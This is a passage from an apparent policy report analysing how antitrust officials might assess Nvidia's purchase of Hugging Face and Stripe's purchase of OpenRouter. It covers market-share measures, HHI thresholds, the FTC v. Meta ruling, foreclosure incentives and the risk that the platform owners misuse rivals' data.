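After defining a market, officials must decide how to measure each company's share of it. In most industries they use sales, but model platforms give away much of their service, and their paying customers buy different things. Hugging Face, for example, could accurately be said to have most of a market measured by downloads but very little of one measured by revenue.

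### What officials can count

The number of models on a hub is the easiest figure to find and probably the least useful. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's complete download history. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4 percent of all downloads, while 2,875 models accounted for half. A rival could therefore meet much of the demand with less than 0.2 percent of the catalogue. Many entries are also copies of one model in different file formats. Nvidia calls itself the site's largest contributor, but it was not among the ten developers with the most downloads.

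Downloads are closer to actual use, but many are automated. vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M during its automatic software tests, though hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day and, for most of their results, ignoring models more than a year old. Even genuine downloads don't measure later use, since a company may run the model a billion times or delete it the same afternoon. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters (another word for weights), which an ordinary laptop can handle, so a share of downloads is a poor guide to demand for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

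Developer counts include dormant accounts unless officials ask for monthly activity. They also don't show differences in use between hubs when developers have accounts with several. If every developer had an account with each of four hubs, each hub would have a quarter of the market by this measure, even if almost nobody used three of them.

Token counts measure activity, but token prices vary widely. Suppose one host processes 900 million tokens of a small open model at 30 cents per million, while another processes 100 million tokens of a leading closed model at $10 per million. The first host has 90 percent of the tokens but only 21 percent of the sales ($270 of $1,270). Officials also have to avoid double counting, because a request sent through OpenRouter appears in both OpenRouter's total and that of the host that ran the model.

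Revenue allows cheap and expensive tokens to be compared, but it leaves out free use. For a router, officials must again choose between counting the fee and counting the customer's whole bill, which is about 19 times larger at OpenRouter's standard rate. Computing time, measured in hours of chip use, suits hosted inference because it shows how much capacity each host supplies. But a badly run host that needs twice as many hours for the same work would look twice as big. A hub would have a very small share by this measure, since most of the computing happens on other people's machines.

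| Measure | Hugging Face | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Models offered | More than 3 million | More than 400 |
| Users, by the companies' own count | More than 18 million | More than 10 million |
| Activity | 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, after removal of repeats | More than 10 trillion tokens a day |
| Annualised revenue | About $150 million | About $140 million, by Sacra's estimate |

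Hugging Face offers thousands of times as many models as OpenRouter, yet the two have similar revenue. Both look small beside total use of AI. OpenRouter handles about 300 trillion tokens a month. In October 2025, ten months before OpenRouter published that figure, Google said its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, over four times as many. Longpre and colleagues cite research that gives closed models 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. If that is still roughly right, Hugging Face would be involved in only about a fifth of AI use even if it supplied every open model.

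The best measure depends on the harm officials suspect. If they worry that Nvidia could change which models and software developers use by default, they should count downloads, excluding repeats. For paid hosting, revenue or computing time makes more sense. For routers, the total spending that passes through each one shows how much business it can direct, and its fees show how much it earns.

### The HHI and its thresholds

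Officials summarise the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of every firm's squared market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. If five firms have shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent of this market contributes 60 percent of the index.

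If the firm with 15 percent buys one of the firms with 10 percent, their combined share of 25 percent contributes 625 to the HHI instead of 325, raising it by 300 to 2,950. The increase is always twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 15 × 10, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If the buyer has no share in the market, the purchase does not change the HHI.

American agencies presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The merger in the example meets this test because it raises the HHI by 300 points to 2,950, even though the merged firm has only 25 percent of the market. The threshold for a "highly concentrated" market had been 2,500. Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis?* explains that the agencies proposed in July 2023 to return to the stricter 1982 threshold of 1,800. The U.S.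 Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission kept that threshold in their final *Merger Guidelines* (2023), which still apply.

The European Commission uses its thresholds mainly to identify mergers that are unlikely to need a closer look. Under its 2004 guidelines for mergers between rivals, it rarely objects if the HHI after the merger is below 1,000, between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250, or above 2,000 with a rise of less than 150. Under its 2008 guidelines, a vertical or conglomerate merger falls below the thresholds if the merged firm's share is under 30 percent in every market concerned and the HHI is under 2,000. Exceeding these thresholds does not create a presumption of harm.

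The European thresholds are about to change. The Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026 for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The new guidelines would probably apply to any Commission review of the Hugging Face deal. Reed Smith notes that the April 2026 draft applied the same thresholds to all types of merger and dropped the 30 percent safe harbour for vertical and conglomerate deals.

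The HHI is of little use in assessing a chipmaker's purchase of a hub, because it measures only the loss of a rival within one market. If Nvidia bought a hub and had owned none before, the deal would not change the HHI for hubs or chips, whether Nvidia then treated AMD's customers well or badly.

Nvidia owns a small rival, the NGC catalogue. If Hugging Face has 85 percent of the market for public hubs, NGC would need a share of only 0.6 percent for the purchase to raise the HHI by more than 100 points and trigger the American presumption. That share would be about 21,000 models, far more than NGC carries, but NGC might reach it if shares are measured by downloads, since companies' servers can fetch its software automatically. The government's choice of measure could therefore determine whether the presumption applies, though a judge would probably give little weight to a presumption that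 rested on so small a rival.

The size of Hugging Face's share may matter more than the change in it. For vertical deals, the American guidelines look at the merged firm's share of a product that its rivals need. If that share is above 50 percent, the agencies generally infer that the firm has monopoly power over the product or is close to it, unless other evidence contradicts it. The agencies would still have to show that makers of rival chips need the hub.

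### Concentration on a hub and among hubs

Longpre and colleagues provide the best data on concentration in open models. Four of the nine researchers worked for Hugging Face, which gave them access to more precise records than the public download counts. They kept the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads and tracked the shares of models, developers and countries from June 2020 to August 2025. Besides the HHI, they used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one participant has everything). The HHI depends mostly on the leaders, while the Gini coefficient reflects inequality across the whole field, including thousands of tiny developers.

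The researchers also had to decide whom to credit for downloads of adapted models. A group called lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently, had 16.4 percent of recent downloads, more than any laboratory. If downloads are credited to whoever trained the original model, that share moves to the laboratories. The researchers consider both methods valid and used each for different results.

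Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists adapted it to particular artistic styles. Concentration fell steeply as the share of developers outside the top 20 grew from 20 percent to more than half. It began to rise again in 2025 as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, took 14 percent between them. Among models created in the study's final year, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent.

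The field is still very fragmented by a competition authority's standards. For models from that final year, the ten leading developers had shares between 2.2 and 16.4 percent, and the squares of those shares add up to about 463. Every other developer had a smaller share, so the rest could add at most about 100. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for developers, which is the sum of all the squared shares, was therefore below 600.

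However, all of those downloads came from Hugging Face. An HHI calculated across hubs from the same data would be 10,000, because the study covers only one hub. Nvidia's lawyers could fairly cite the study to show that no laboratory dominates open models, but it does not show that Hugging Face faces competition. To measure competition between hubs, officials would need the download logs of ModelScope, Kaggle and other hubs, cleaned by the same rules.

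### FTC v. Meta

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how quickly market shares can go out of date. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014, and the agency let both deals through. At the end of 2020 the agency sued, alleging that Meta had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying rivals it saw as threats. The agency defined this market as apps for sharing with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

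By the trial in spring 2025, people were using these apps very differently. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Americans spent 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They mostly watched videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg examined what users did during outages and when India banned TikTok, and concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market. His two early opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018.

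Since the apps are free, Boasberg had to choose a measure of market share. He preferred time spent to the number of users, because most people have several of the apps and a count of users would treat two minutes on Instagram like two hours on TikTok. He still checked his results against daily and monthly users, which is a good model for officials with several imperfect measures. (Time spent would be a bad measure for a hub, where a long visit may just mean that the search page is poor.)

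Meta accounted for about 30 percent of time spent. With YouTube excluded, its share was 54 percent, down from 58 percent in 2022. Boasberg held that even 54 percent was too low for a monopoly, especially since it was falling. He also required the agency to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, not in 2020, because the statute it sued under covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

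The Federal Trade Commission gave notice of its appeal on 20 January 2026. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), it argued that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the agency. In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas et al. as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2026), they argue that a court should judge the facts at the time of the complaint, because using the verdict date rewards defendants for delay. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) also criticized the judge's market definition and his heavy reliance on Meta's own experiments. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), by contrast, sided with Meta and asked the court to uphold the ruling. The agency was still seeking to revive the case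 in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The states' concern about delay is reasonable, but a court that considered only the facts from 2020 might break up a company over a monopoly that no longer existed. The states partly address this problem by proposing that the court decide whether the company broke the law using the facts at the time of filing, and choose the remedy using the facts at the end of the case.

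### Market shares that change within months

Social media took several years to change enough to defeat the government's case, but AI platforms can change that much during a single merger review. OpenRouter's backers, cited by Dina, say its token volume has doubled every few months. If a router with 2 percent of the market doubled its volume every three months while the rest of the market doubled in a year, it would have 14 percent by the end of a one-year review. Such growth rarely lasts, but officials who relied on the previous year's accounts would greatly underestimate the router's size.

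Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) advises companies in fast-moving technology markets to gather evidence that past shares do not predict future competition. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *General Dynamics* (1974). It let a coal merger stand because the target had already committed most of its reserves to long-term contracts, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete for new contracts. Nvidia could similarly argue that GitHub or a cloud firm will soon offer a full model hub.

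The usual reply is that merger law already covers future harm to competition. In the Meta case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to prove an existing monopoly thirteen years after the purchase of Instagram. Under section 7 of the Clayton Act, the government only has to prove a probable loss of competition, and it can sue before the companies combine. Judge Boasberg's rule that the FTC must prove a current or imminent violation at the time of judgment also comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, whereas the Justice Department, which is examining the Hugging Face deal, sues under other statutes. The rule could matter more for Stripe's completed purchase, because the FTC would have to meet it if it challenged the purchase in court in 2030 and the rule still stood.

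The reply is legally sound, but it doesn't make the forecast easier. Rapid change can also make a company a greater threat to competition than its current share suggests, as when a router is growing faster than its rivals. Officials should therefore ask for monthly figures for at least two years and the companies' own forecasts from before the deal.

For Hugging Face, market share data covering many years would probably help the deal's opponents. The leading developers on the site have changed almost completely since 2021, from Google, Meta and OpenAI to DeepSeek, Qwen and groups that repackage models. Yet Longpre and colleagues describe the site as the main global platform for open models since 2019. A lead that has survived several generations of models is better evidence of lasting power than a high share in any one month. OpenRouter has existed only since 2023, and at least one well-funded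 competitor entered on the day Stripe announced its purchase. Even an accurate share of the routing market would therefore be a much weaker guide to OpenRouter's position a year later.

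## Testing whether the new owner could shut out rivals

Reuters reported on 28 October 2026, as Stan recounts, that the Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt its rivals. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried in La República's *El Departamento de Justicia investiga el acuerdo de Nvidia con Hugging Face* (2026) described the concern as excessive control over the distribution of AI models. The department declined to comment, and any eventual lawsuit may make different claims.

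Whether the new owner could shut out rivals matters more than the question about distribution. Hugging Face is already the main distribution point for open models, and a new owner wouldn't make it bigger. But the platform, which now gains little from developers' choice of chips, would belong to a company that gains a great deal when they choose its own. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the reviews to centre on Nvidia's promise of hardware neutrality, which means treating all makers' chips alike in support, defaults, ranking and performance work.

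Officials assess the risk of foreclosure by asking, in turn, whether the merged firm could shut rivals out or make their access worse, whether it would earn more by doing so than by leaving them alone, and whether competition would suffer as a result. The case for foreclosure fails unless the answer to all three questions is yes. The European Commission set out this sequence in its 2008 guidelines on vertical and conglomerate mergers, and American officials consider much the same points.

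In many such cases, the buyer wants to own something its rivals need to make their products. Nvidia's abandoned purchase of Arm, whose designs go into other companies' chips, was one example. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, an analysis by the IT company noze, points out that Hugging Face is instead a distribution channel downstream of the chips. AMD can design and sell a chip without Hugging Face, but it could lose developers who would otherwise have tried that chip. Such a loss is usually harder to prove, because a company can look for customers elsewhere.

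The ten civil society organisations raised the same worry in their letter to European authorities, published by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group. In the passage that Bologa quotes, they warn that Nvidia could steer open-source AI in Europe "towards dependence on its own solutions". The passage does not explain how Nvidia would do this, so officials would have to work that out. The warning fits the legal test well, since developers who can use fewer makes of chip have less choice. The organisations also want authorities to protect Europe's strategic autonomy, but that aim fits the test badly because a market with four strong American chipmakers would be competitive and still leave Europe dependent. In ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a coalition made a similar argument about software and chips.

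### What Nvidia could do with the site

#### Search order and recommendations

Hugging Face decides the order of its search results and which models to feature. Nvidia could hurt other laboratories by placing its own models above similar ones from Qwen or Mistral. It could also favour model versions that suit its hardware. Developers often compress one model into several formats, and Nvidia's newest chips can directly process a compact format called NVFP4. If a search returned the NVFP4 version first, a developer with AMD hardware would have to look further for one that ran well, and a beginner might assume that the model needed an Nvidia chip.

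If the new owner moved rivals' models down in Hugging Face's search results, officials could detect it by running the same searches every week from new accounts and comparing the order of the models with their download counts. They would also need results from before the deal, because Hugging Face adjusts its rankings even without a change of owner. Its records of ranking experiments would be better evidence, since they show what the engineers were trying to increase.

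#### Default hardware in hosted inference

When a customer rents a machine from Hugging Face to run a model, the site can suggest a configuration. If Nvidia owned the site, it could have it always suggest Nvidia chips, even when Amazon's or Intel's would do the job for less. Rival chipmakers would lose orders and some customers would overpay. To test for this, officials could compare each suggestion with the cheapest option of the same speed, then check how many customers accept the suggestion.

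Hugging Face's hosting is too small for this to matter much by itself. The company earns $150 million a year from all its services, while Nvidia's data-centre business sold about $51 billion in the three months to October 2025.

#### Support in shared libraries

The Transformers library reaches many more people than the hosting business. It runs on top of PyTorch, a more basic library that translates most of a model's operations for each make of chip. A foundation oversees PyTorch, so buying Hugging Face would not give Nvidia control of it. Most models would probably still run on AMD's chips, though they might run slowly. Speed depends on kernels, short programs tuned to particular hardware, and Hugging Face's engineers help decide which kernels its libraries load. The company also maintains Optimum, a set of add-on libraries for hardware from Intel, Amazon and others.

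Nvidia could let support for rivals' chips fall behind without rejecting any of their contributions. AMD's engineers could still submit improvements, but Hugging Face has to review them, and could take six weeks longer than it does now. If a new model stays popular for six months, owners of AMD's chips would miss nearly a quarter of that time. Intel, Google and Amazon would face the same problem. The delay could also affect other software, because developers of programs such as vLLM often work from the Transformers version of a new model.

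Much of the evidence would be public. Anyone can see on GitHub when AMD's engineers proposed a change, when a reviewer replied and when Hugging Face accepted it. Officials could compare the waiting times for Nvidia's and its rivals' proposals over the past two years, then do the same after the deal. They could also measure how fast the same model runs on each make of chip after every update. Neither method would reveal work that nobody started, for instance because Hugging Face had moved three engineers from Amazon's chips to Nvidia's, so officials would also need staffing plans.

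#### Terms for rival hosts

Hugging Face passes requests to outside hosts, some of which, such as Cerebras, use chips they designed themselves. Nvidia could charge these hosts more, list them lower on a model's page, or send them fewer requests when the customer has not named a host. Nvidia is less likely to target hosts that buy its chips, because it already profits from their growth.

Nvidia has more power over its customers through its supply of chips. Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI*, and Nvidia could deliver new chips to that business before it supplied Together AI or Fireworks AI. Nvidia has about 85 percent of the AI chip market, according to an estimate in FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, so it could make its customers wait. But it would be pushing large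 buyers towards AMD to help a very small hosting business. Officials could check delivery dates against order dates, and compare the fees and request volumes of hosts with similar prices and reliability.

#### Bundling with CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, is free but works only on Nvidia's hardware, and its licence restricts attempts to translate its output for other makers' chips. Developers have built on it for almost twenty years, so a rival with an equally fast chip must still persuade them to replace or rewrite code. French officials put abuse by chip suppliers first in their 2024 list of AI competition risks and named CUDA, according to heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*.

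Nvidia could make Hugging Face's newest features work only with CUDA, or sell Hugging Face company accounts together with its own paid software at a price rivals couldn't match. It could also offer larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who buy Hugging Face accounts. Justice Department officials are reportedly asking whether Nvidia made a similar offer to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Officials could check this using allocation records, sales emails and the price of each product sold separately. Bologa writes that Nvidia also seeks exclusive arrangements that would tie the platform to its own products, but she doesn't name the other parties, so officials would need to investigate the claim before treating it as evidence.

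The most substantial concern about bundling is that Nvidia could neglect Hugging Face's libraries, which make it easier for developers to leave Nvidia. Most users of Transformers never write code for chips directly, because the library runs the model on whatever hardware they have. If Nvidia neglected the libraries, developers who were about to stop needing CUDA could remain dependent on it. Nvidia could reply that most developers already use CUDA and that the deal would change little, but that is true only of those who write code for chips directly.

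### Refusal and gradual disadvantage

Nvidia could cut rivals off outright, for instance by removing AMD's code from Transformers or closing their accounts. Everybody would notice within hours, and rivals could respond by copying the software. When the company behind Redis, a popular open-source database, tightened its licence in March 2024, Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a free copy called Valkey about a week later. Chipmakers have the money and the motive to do the same with Transformers, whose licence lets anyone copy and change it. Publishers could upload their models elsewhere, and copies of most of the files would remain on other people's machines.

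A gradual decline gives rivals no clear moment to act. Copying a library takes seconds, but somebody must then maintain it, add every new model and persuade thousands of other projects to use it. Few companies would pay for that just because AMD's code had arrived a few weeks late. Each delay would also have an innocent explanation, since Nvidia's chips have the most users and any owner of Hugging Face would probably support them first.

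Under the European Commission's 2008 guidelines, officials can object to a deal that would gradually disadvantage rivals, because they only have to show that rivals would compete less effectively, not that they would leave the market. Deliberate delays are hard to tell from ordinary ones, so an authority should record waiting times, search results and chip speeds before the deal closes, when Hugging Face still has no reason to favour anyone.

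### Would it pay?

If Nvidia disadvantaged rivals, some users would leave and Hugging Face would earn less. If Hugging Face lost a fifth of its $150 million annual revenue, the loss would be $30 million a year. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would need $30 million / 0.75, or $40 million, in extra chip sales each year to break even. At the 73.4 percent margin that FitzGerald gives, it would need $41 million.

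This calculation overstates the cost because Hugging Face would also save the expense of serving the users who left. Even the overstated figure is less than Nvidia's data-centre sales in two hours. The table repeats the calculation for larger losses and compares them with yearly data-centre sales of about $205 billion, which is four times Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2025.

| What Nvidia loses | Loss | Chip sales needed to break even | Share of a year's data-centre sales |
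|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of Hugging Face's yearly revenue | $30 million | $40 million | 0.02 percent |
| All of its yearly revenue | $150 million | $200 million | 0.1 percent |
| A fifth of the purchase price | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.7 percent |
| The whole purchase price | $12.9 billion | $17.2 billion | 8.4 percent |

The lower two rows include lasting damage to the site. Nvidia would suffer that loss once and could recover it over several years. On these figures, the risk of losing Hugging Face's revenue would hardly deter Nvidia from shutting out rivals.

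The calculation leaves out the effect on demand for chips, which could matter much more. Nvidia gains when open models spread, because people need hardware to run them. If open models accounted for a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, roughly their share of AI use, they would bring in about $41 billion a year. A 1 percent fall in the use of open models would then cost Nvidia $410 million in sales, about ten times the $40 million in the first calculation. Nvidia would recover some of this because developers of closed models also buy its chips, but Google runs its models largely on its own chips.

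This is a good reason for Nvidia not to damage the site for everyone, such as by charging for downloads or slowing them down. It is a much weaker reason not to harm only users of rival chips, because developers with Nvidia chips would keep using open models as before. Developers with rival chips could give up on the model, move to another site or buy from Nvidia next time. Nvidia would lose few chip sales in any of these cases, because those developers hadn't been buying its chips.

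Some customers might run both makes of chip, however, and large ones could punish Nvidia by giving AMD their next order. Officials should ask them whether they would do so over a matter as small as late library support. Nvidia also gains nothing immediately from a new customer if it has already sold every chip it can get made, because the customer has to wait. In a shortage, its motive would therefore be to keep developers from getting used to rival chips before supply catches up.

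The law against abuse of dominance could also deter Nvidia. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that when the European Commission judges how likely a firm is to adopt a strategy, it should take into account that the strategy might be illegal. But enforcement is slow. French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and the inquiry was still open in July 2026, when the authority's chief investigator would say only that it was nearing its end (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A few weeks' delay in a software library would be harder to prove than most abuses, and a fine might come years after developers had chosen their chips.

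Nvidia's past behaviour can help where the calculations are incomplete. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers, and promised to keep access open. 鲍 reports that the Justice Department has examined that deal too. Officials can check whether AMD's customers have since waited longer for fixes and features. A year of equal treatment would be real evidence in Nvidia's favour, but it would not be conclusive while Nvidia needs approval for a larger deal.

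The documents in which Nvidia's managers justified the price would be even more useful. Axios sees the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over the software and tools behind AI. If the managers' forecasts relied on developers switching from rival chips, Nvidia will struggle to deny that motive. If the managers instead expected more people to use open models and buy chips of every make, the price has a harmless explanation.

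### Would competition among chipmakers suffer?

Large customers buy most AI chips, and Hugging Face has little influence over them. A cloud firm that spends billions of dollars on chips tests the hardware itself and employs people to write software for it. AMD has won multibillion-dollar business from AI laboratories and cloud operators, and Google designs its own processors with Broadcom, according to 鲍. None of these customers would abandon a rival's chip over a late library update.

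Chipmakers also differ in how much they need the hub. A summary of a 2024 opinion by the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) describes Alphabet, Google's parent, as present at every stage of the generative AI business and Nvidia at only some. Google can promote its chips through its own cloud, model catalogue and programming tools. AMD and Intel have nothing comparable, and a startup with a new chip may depend on Hugging Face's libraries for almost all of its first users. The harm would therefore fall mostly on smaller chipmakers and on the universities, startups and other companies that might have bought from them.

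If Nvidia's $205 billion is 85 percent of the market, AI chip sales total about $240 billion a year, of which rivals' sales are about $36 billion. For a rough estimate, suppose that smaller customers account for half of the total, that Hugging Face influences 10 percent of their spending, and that worse support moves 5 percent of the spending it influences from rivals to Nvidia. Rivals would then lose about $600 million a year. That is fifteen times what Nvidia would need to gain to break even on the lost revenue, but less than 2 percent of rivals' sales.

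The last three assumptions are guesses, and an authority would have to replace them with evidence. Still, the result shows why the analysis shouldn't end with incentive. Nvidia is so much larger than Hugging Face that almost any strategy to shut out rivals would be profitable, including many that would make little difference to competition.

The effect could grow over time. Students and startups learn on the hardware that works without trouble, and some of them later choose chips for large companies. A rival also needs a wide range of users to find the faults in its software. Because one company already makes 85 percent of sales, even a modest setback to its competitors could keep prices high for longer. This theory is reasonable, but a court would want proof that developers' early habits affect later purchases. Officials could ask companies that started on AMD's or Google's chips what they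 bought as they grew and why.

On current public evidence, Nvidia probably could use the shared libraries to disadvantage rivals and could well have a reason to. Nobody has yet shown that this would harm rivals enough to weaken competition for AI chips as a whole. A case limited to smaller customers would be easier to make if the government could show that they form a separate market.

### Stripe and OpenRouter

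Stripe has less to gain from steering requests to particular hosts. It sells payments and billing software, not chips or models, so it earns nothing extra when OpenRouter chooses one host over another. Many AI companies, including some of OpenRouter's competitors, could also be customers for Stripe's payment services, and Stripe would risk losing their business if it treated them badly.

OpenRouter has the means to favour a host, because many customers let its software choose one for them. It could sell better placement, and hosts that refused to pay would lose traffic. But OpenRouter could have done that as an independent company, so the concern is specific to the merger only if Stripe's ownership makes paid placement more likely. Customers could also respond quickly by naming a host themselves or sending the same request through another router.

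The more plausible concern is that Stripe would use OpenRouter to sell payment processing. Suppose Stripe offered OpenRouter's best prices only to companies that also processed their payments with Stripe, and OpenRouter lost a fifth of its estimated $140 million revenue, or $28 million, as a result. If we assume Stripe keeps half a cent of each dollar it processes, after paying banks and card networks, it would need $5.6 billion of extra payments to recover that loss. That is about 0.4 percent of the $1.4 trillion it handled in 2024, proportionally a much larger gain than Nvidia's break-even figure of 0.02 percent of sales. Companies that wanted to keep another payment processor could also replace OpenRouter with one of its many rivals.

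Conversely, Stripe could use payments to sell routing, for example by charging OpenRouter's customers lower card fees. Those customers would benefit at first. The discount would harm competition only if rival routers could not match it and became too weak to keep OpenRouter's prices down later. Ramp could respond by combining its router with its own financial products. A small gateway company might not be able to match the discount, but companies could still run LiteLLM for free.

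Bundling OpenRouter with Metronome, Stripe's usage-billing business, deserves the closest look. A company that resells AI to its own customers needs to know how many tokens each of them used. OpenRouter has those records for the requests it handles, and Stripe could send them to Metronome immediately but to rival billing services hours late or with details missing. Customers can export their logs, which limits the harm, but a delayed export is little help to a company that wants to cut off users as soon as their prepaid balance runs out. Officials could test for this by connecting Metronome and a rival service to the same OpenRouter account and comparing what data each receives and when.

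## Testing for misuse of rivals' data and loss of future competition

Nvidia could gain an advantage from owning Hugging Face even if it treated every chipmaker's code equally. AMD, Intel and many developers of competing models do part of their work on the site, so its owner could learn things they would never tell a competitor. The European Commission's 2008 guidelines warn that a firm with such knowledge may compete less hard where it sees no threat, and that its rivals may be less willing to expand. The American guidelines of 2023 add that rivals may stop using a useful service to protect their secrets, so a deal can do harm even if the new owner never looks at their data.

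### What a hub and a router can see

Both platforms already publish a good deal of data, so the owner gains an information advantage only from the data that outsiders can't see. Anyone can look up a model's recent downloads on Hugging Face, and OpenRouter ranks models by use. *Demand for LLMs* also lists the weekly token use of named applications, such as 17.4 billion tokens for the chatbot service Chub AI in April 2025.

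| Information | What anyone can see | What only the platform can see |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are rising | Download counts, trending lists, token rankings | The same figures by the hour and by customer |
| Which companies test them | Applications that let OpenRouter show their use | Most other companies with an account |
| On which chips | Almost nothing | Machines rented through Hugging Face, and clues in download requests |
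| At what price | Hosts' list prices | Negotiated discounts and each customer's total spending |
| Private repositories | Nothing | Names, sizes, dates and members, and the files if staff open them |
| Request records | Totals for each model | The model, host, length and delay of every request |

Hugging Face's download software reports which version of PyTorch a machine uses, unless the user turns this off, and versions built for AMD's chips usually carry an identifying label. Hugging Face could therefore estimate which companies have started trying AMD's hardware, possibly months before they order any. The estimate would be rough because many people download without logging in.

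Companies that rent dedicated machines from Hugging Face can close them to the public internet, but not hide them from Hugging Face itself. To set this up, Hugging Face asks for the customer's Amazon cloud account number, according to its *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation*.

A company that runs a router can infer a lot without reading users' prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues identified automated agents on OpenRouter from requests that involved several steps or called outside tools. OpenRouter also learns about some models before their release, because laboratories use its Stealth Program to test them under code names. One such model, Quasar Alpha, turned out in April 2025 to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

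After the deal, Hugging Face's engineers would work for Nvidia, and what other companies show them before a launch may be more sensitive than anything in a log. A laboratory that wants its model to work in the Transformers library on launch day has to show the engineers its design beforehand. Chipmakers presumably do the same with hardware they haven't shipped, and Hugging Face has listed a Hardware Partner Program among its services since at least 2022.

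### How an owner could profit

Nvidia could use early knowledge to decide what to build. If a new type of model were spreading in private repositories, Nvidia could tune its software for it weeks before AMD noticed the demand. Customers with Nvidia's chips would benefit, so officials would have to show that the harm to AMD outweighed that benefit. Officials could object more easily if Nvidia had learned about the model from AMD's unreleased work.

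Targeted pricing could be worth more. Suppose 100 customers each plan to buy $10 million of Nvidia's chips, and ten of them are seriously testing AMD's. A 20 percent discount would keep those ten. If Nvidia doesn't know who they are, it must offer the discount to everyone, which gives up $2 million on each of the other 90, or $180 million. At a gross margin of 73 percent, the ten would bring in only about $53 million of profit after the discount. With Hugging Face's records, Nvidia could offer the discount to those ten alone and earn the $53 million without cutting prices for the other 90.

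The ten customers in this example pay less, which is normally a benefit of competition. But the other 90 may miss out on a discount that Nvidia would have offered if it had been less sure of keeping them, and AMD loses the early buyers it needs to improve its software. Officials could test for this by checking whether Nvidia's sales staff offered discounts soon after a customer began using rival chips on Hugging Face.

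An owner can also use platform data to choose which companies to buy. In 2013, Facebook bought Onavo, whose app carried its users' internet traffic. According to documents that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018, Facebook used Onavo's data to track WhatsApp's growth before buying the company for $19 billion. Nvidia invests in many AI startups and could use Hugging Face's data in a similar way.

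Stripe doesn't make or run models, so it has less use for hosts' secrets. But Stripe says its customers include the vast majority of companies building with AI. It can already see much of their revenue, and OpenRouter's records would show what some of them spend on models. If a company collects $1 million a month through Stripe and spends $600,000 through OpenRouter, Stripe would know that at most $400,000 of that revenue is left for everything else. This would help it judge how large a fee the company could afford, or whether to lend it money. Rival billing firms would see revenue but not this spending.

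### What the privacy and data terms allow

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) promise "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep private repositories confidential, but let the company access or share private information as its privacy policy permits. According to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, that policy lets Hugging Face share user information with businesses that join its corporate group through an acquisition. Staff may also open users' content without consent for purposes such as security and legal compliance.

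The terms also let Hugging Face learn from customers' use of its services to improve "those Services". Nvidia's lawyers could argue that this covers making Nvidia's chips run better on the site. A rival would disagree, but might never find out what Nvidia had done. In any case, Hugging Face can change its terms with ten days' notice.

Hugging Face keeps less data about hosted inference. According to its *Inference Providers documentation*, it doesn't store the request or the response when it passes a request to an outside host, but it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days. It must still record who used which service to bill customers.

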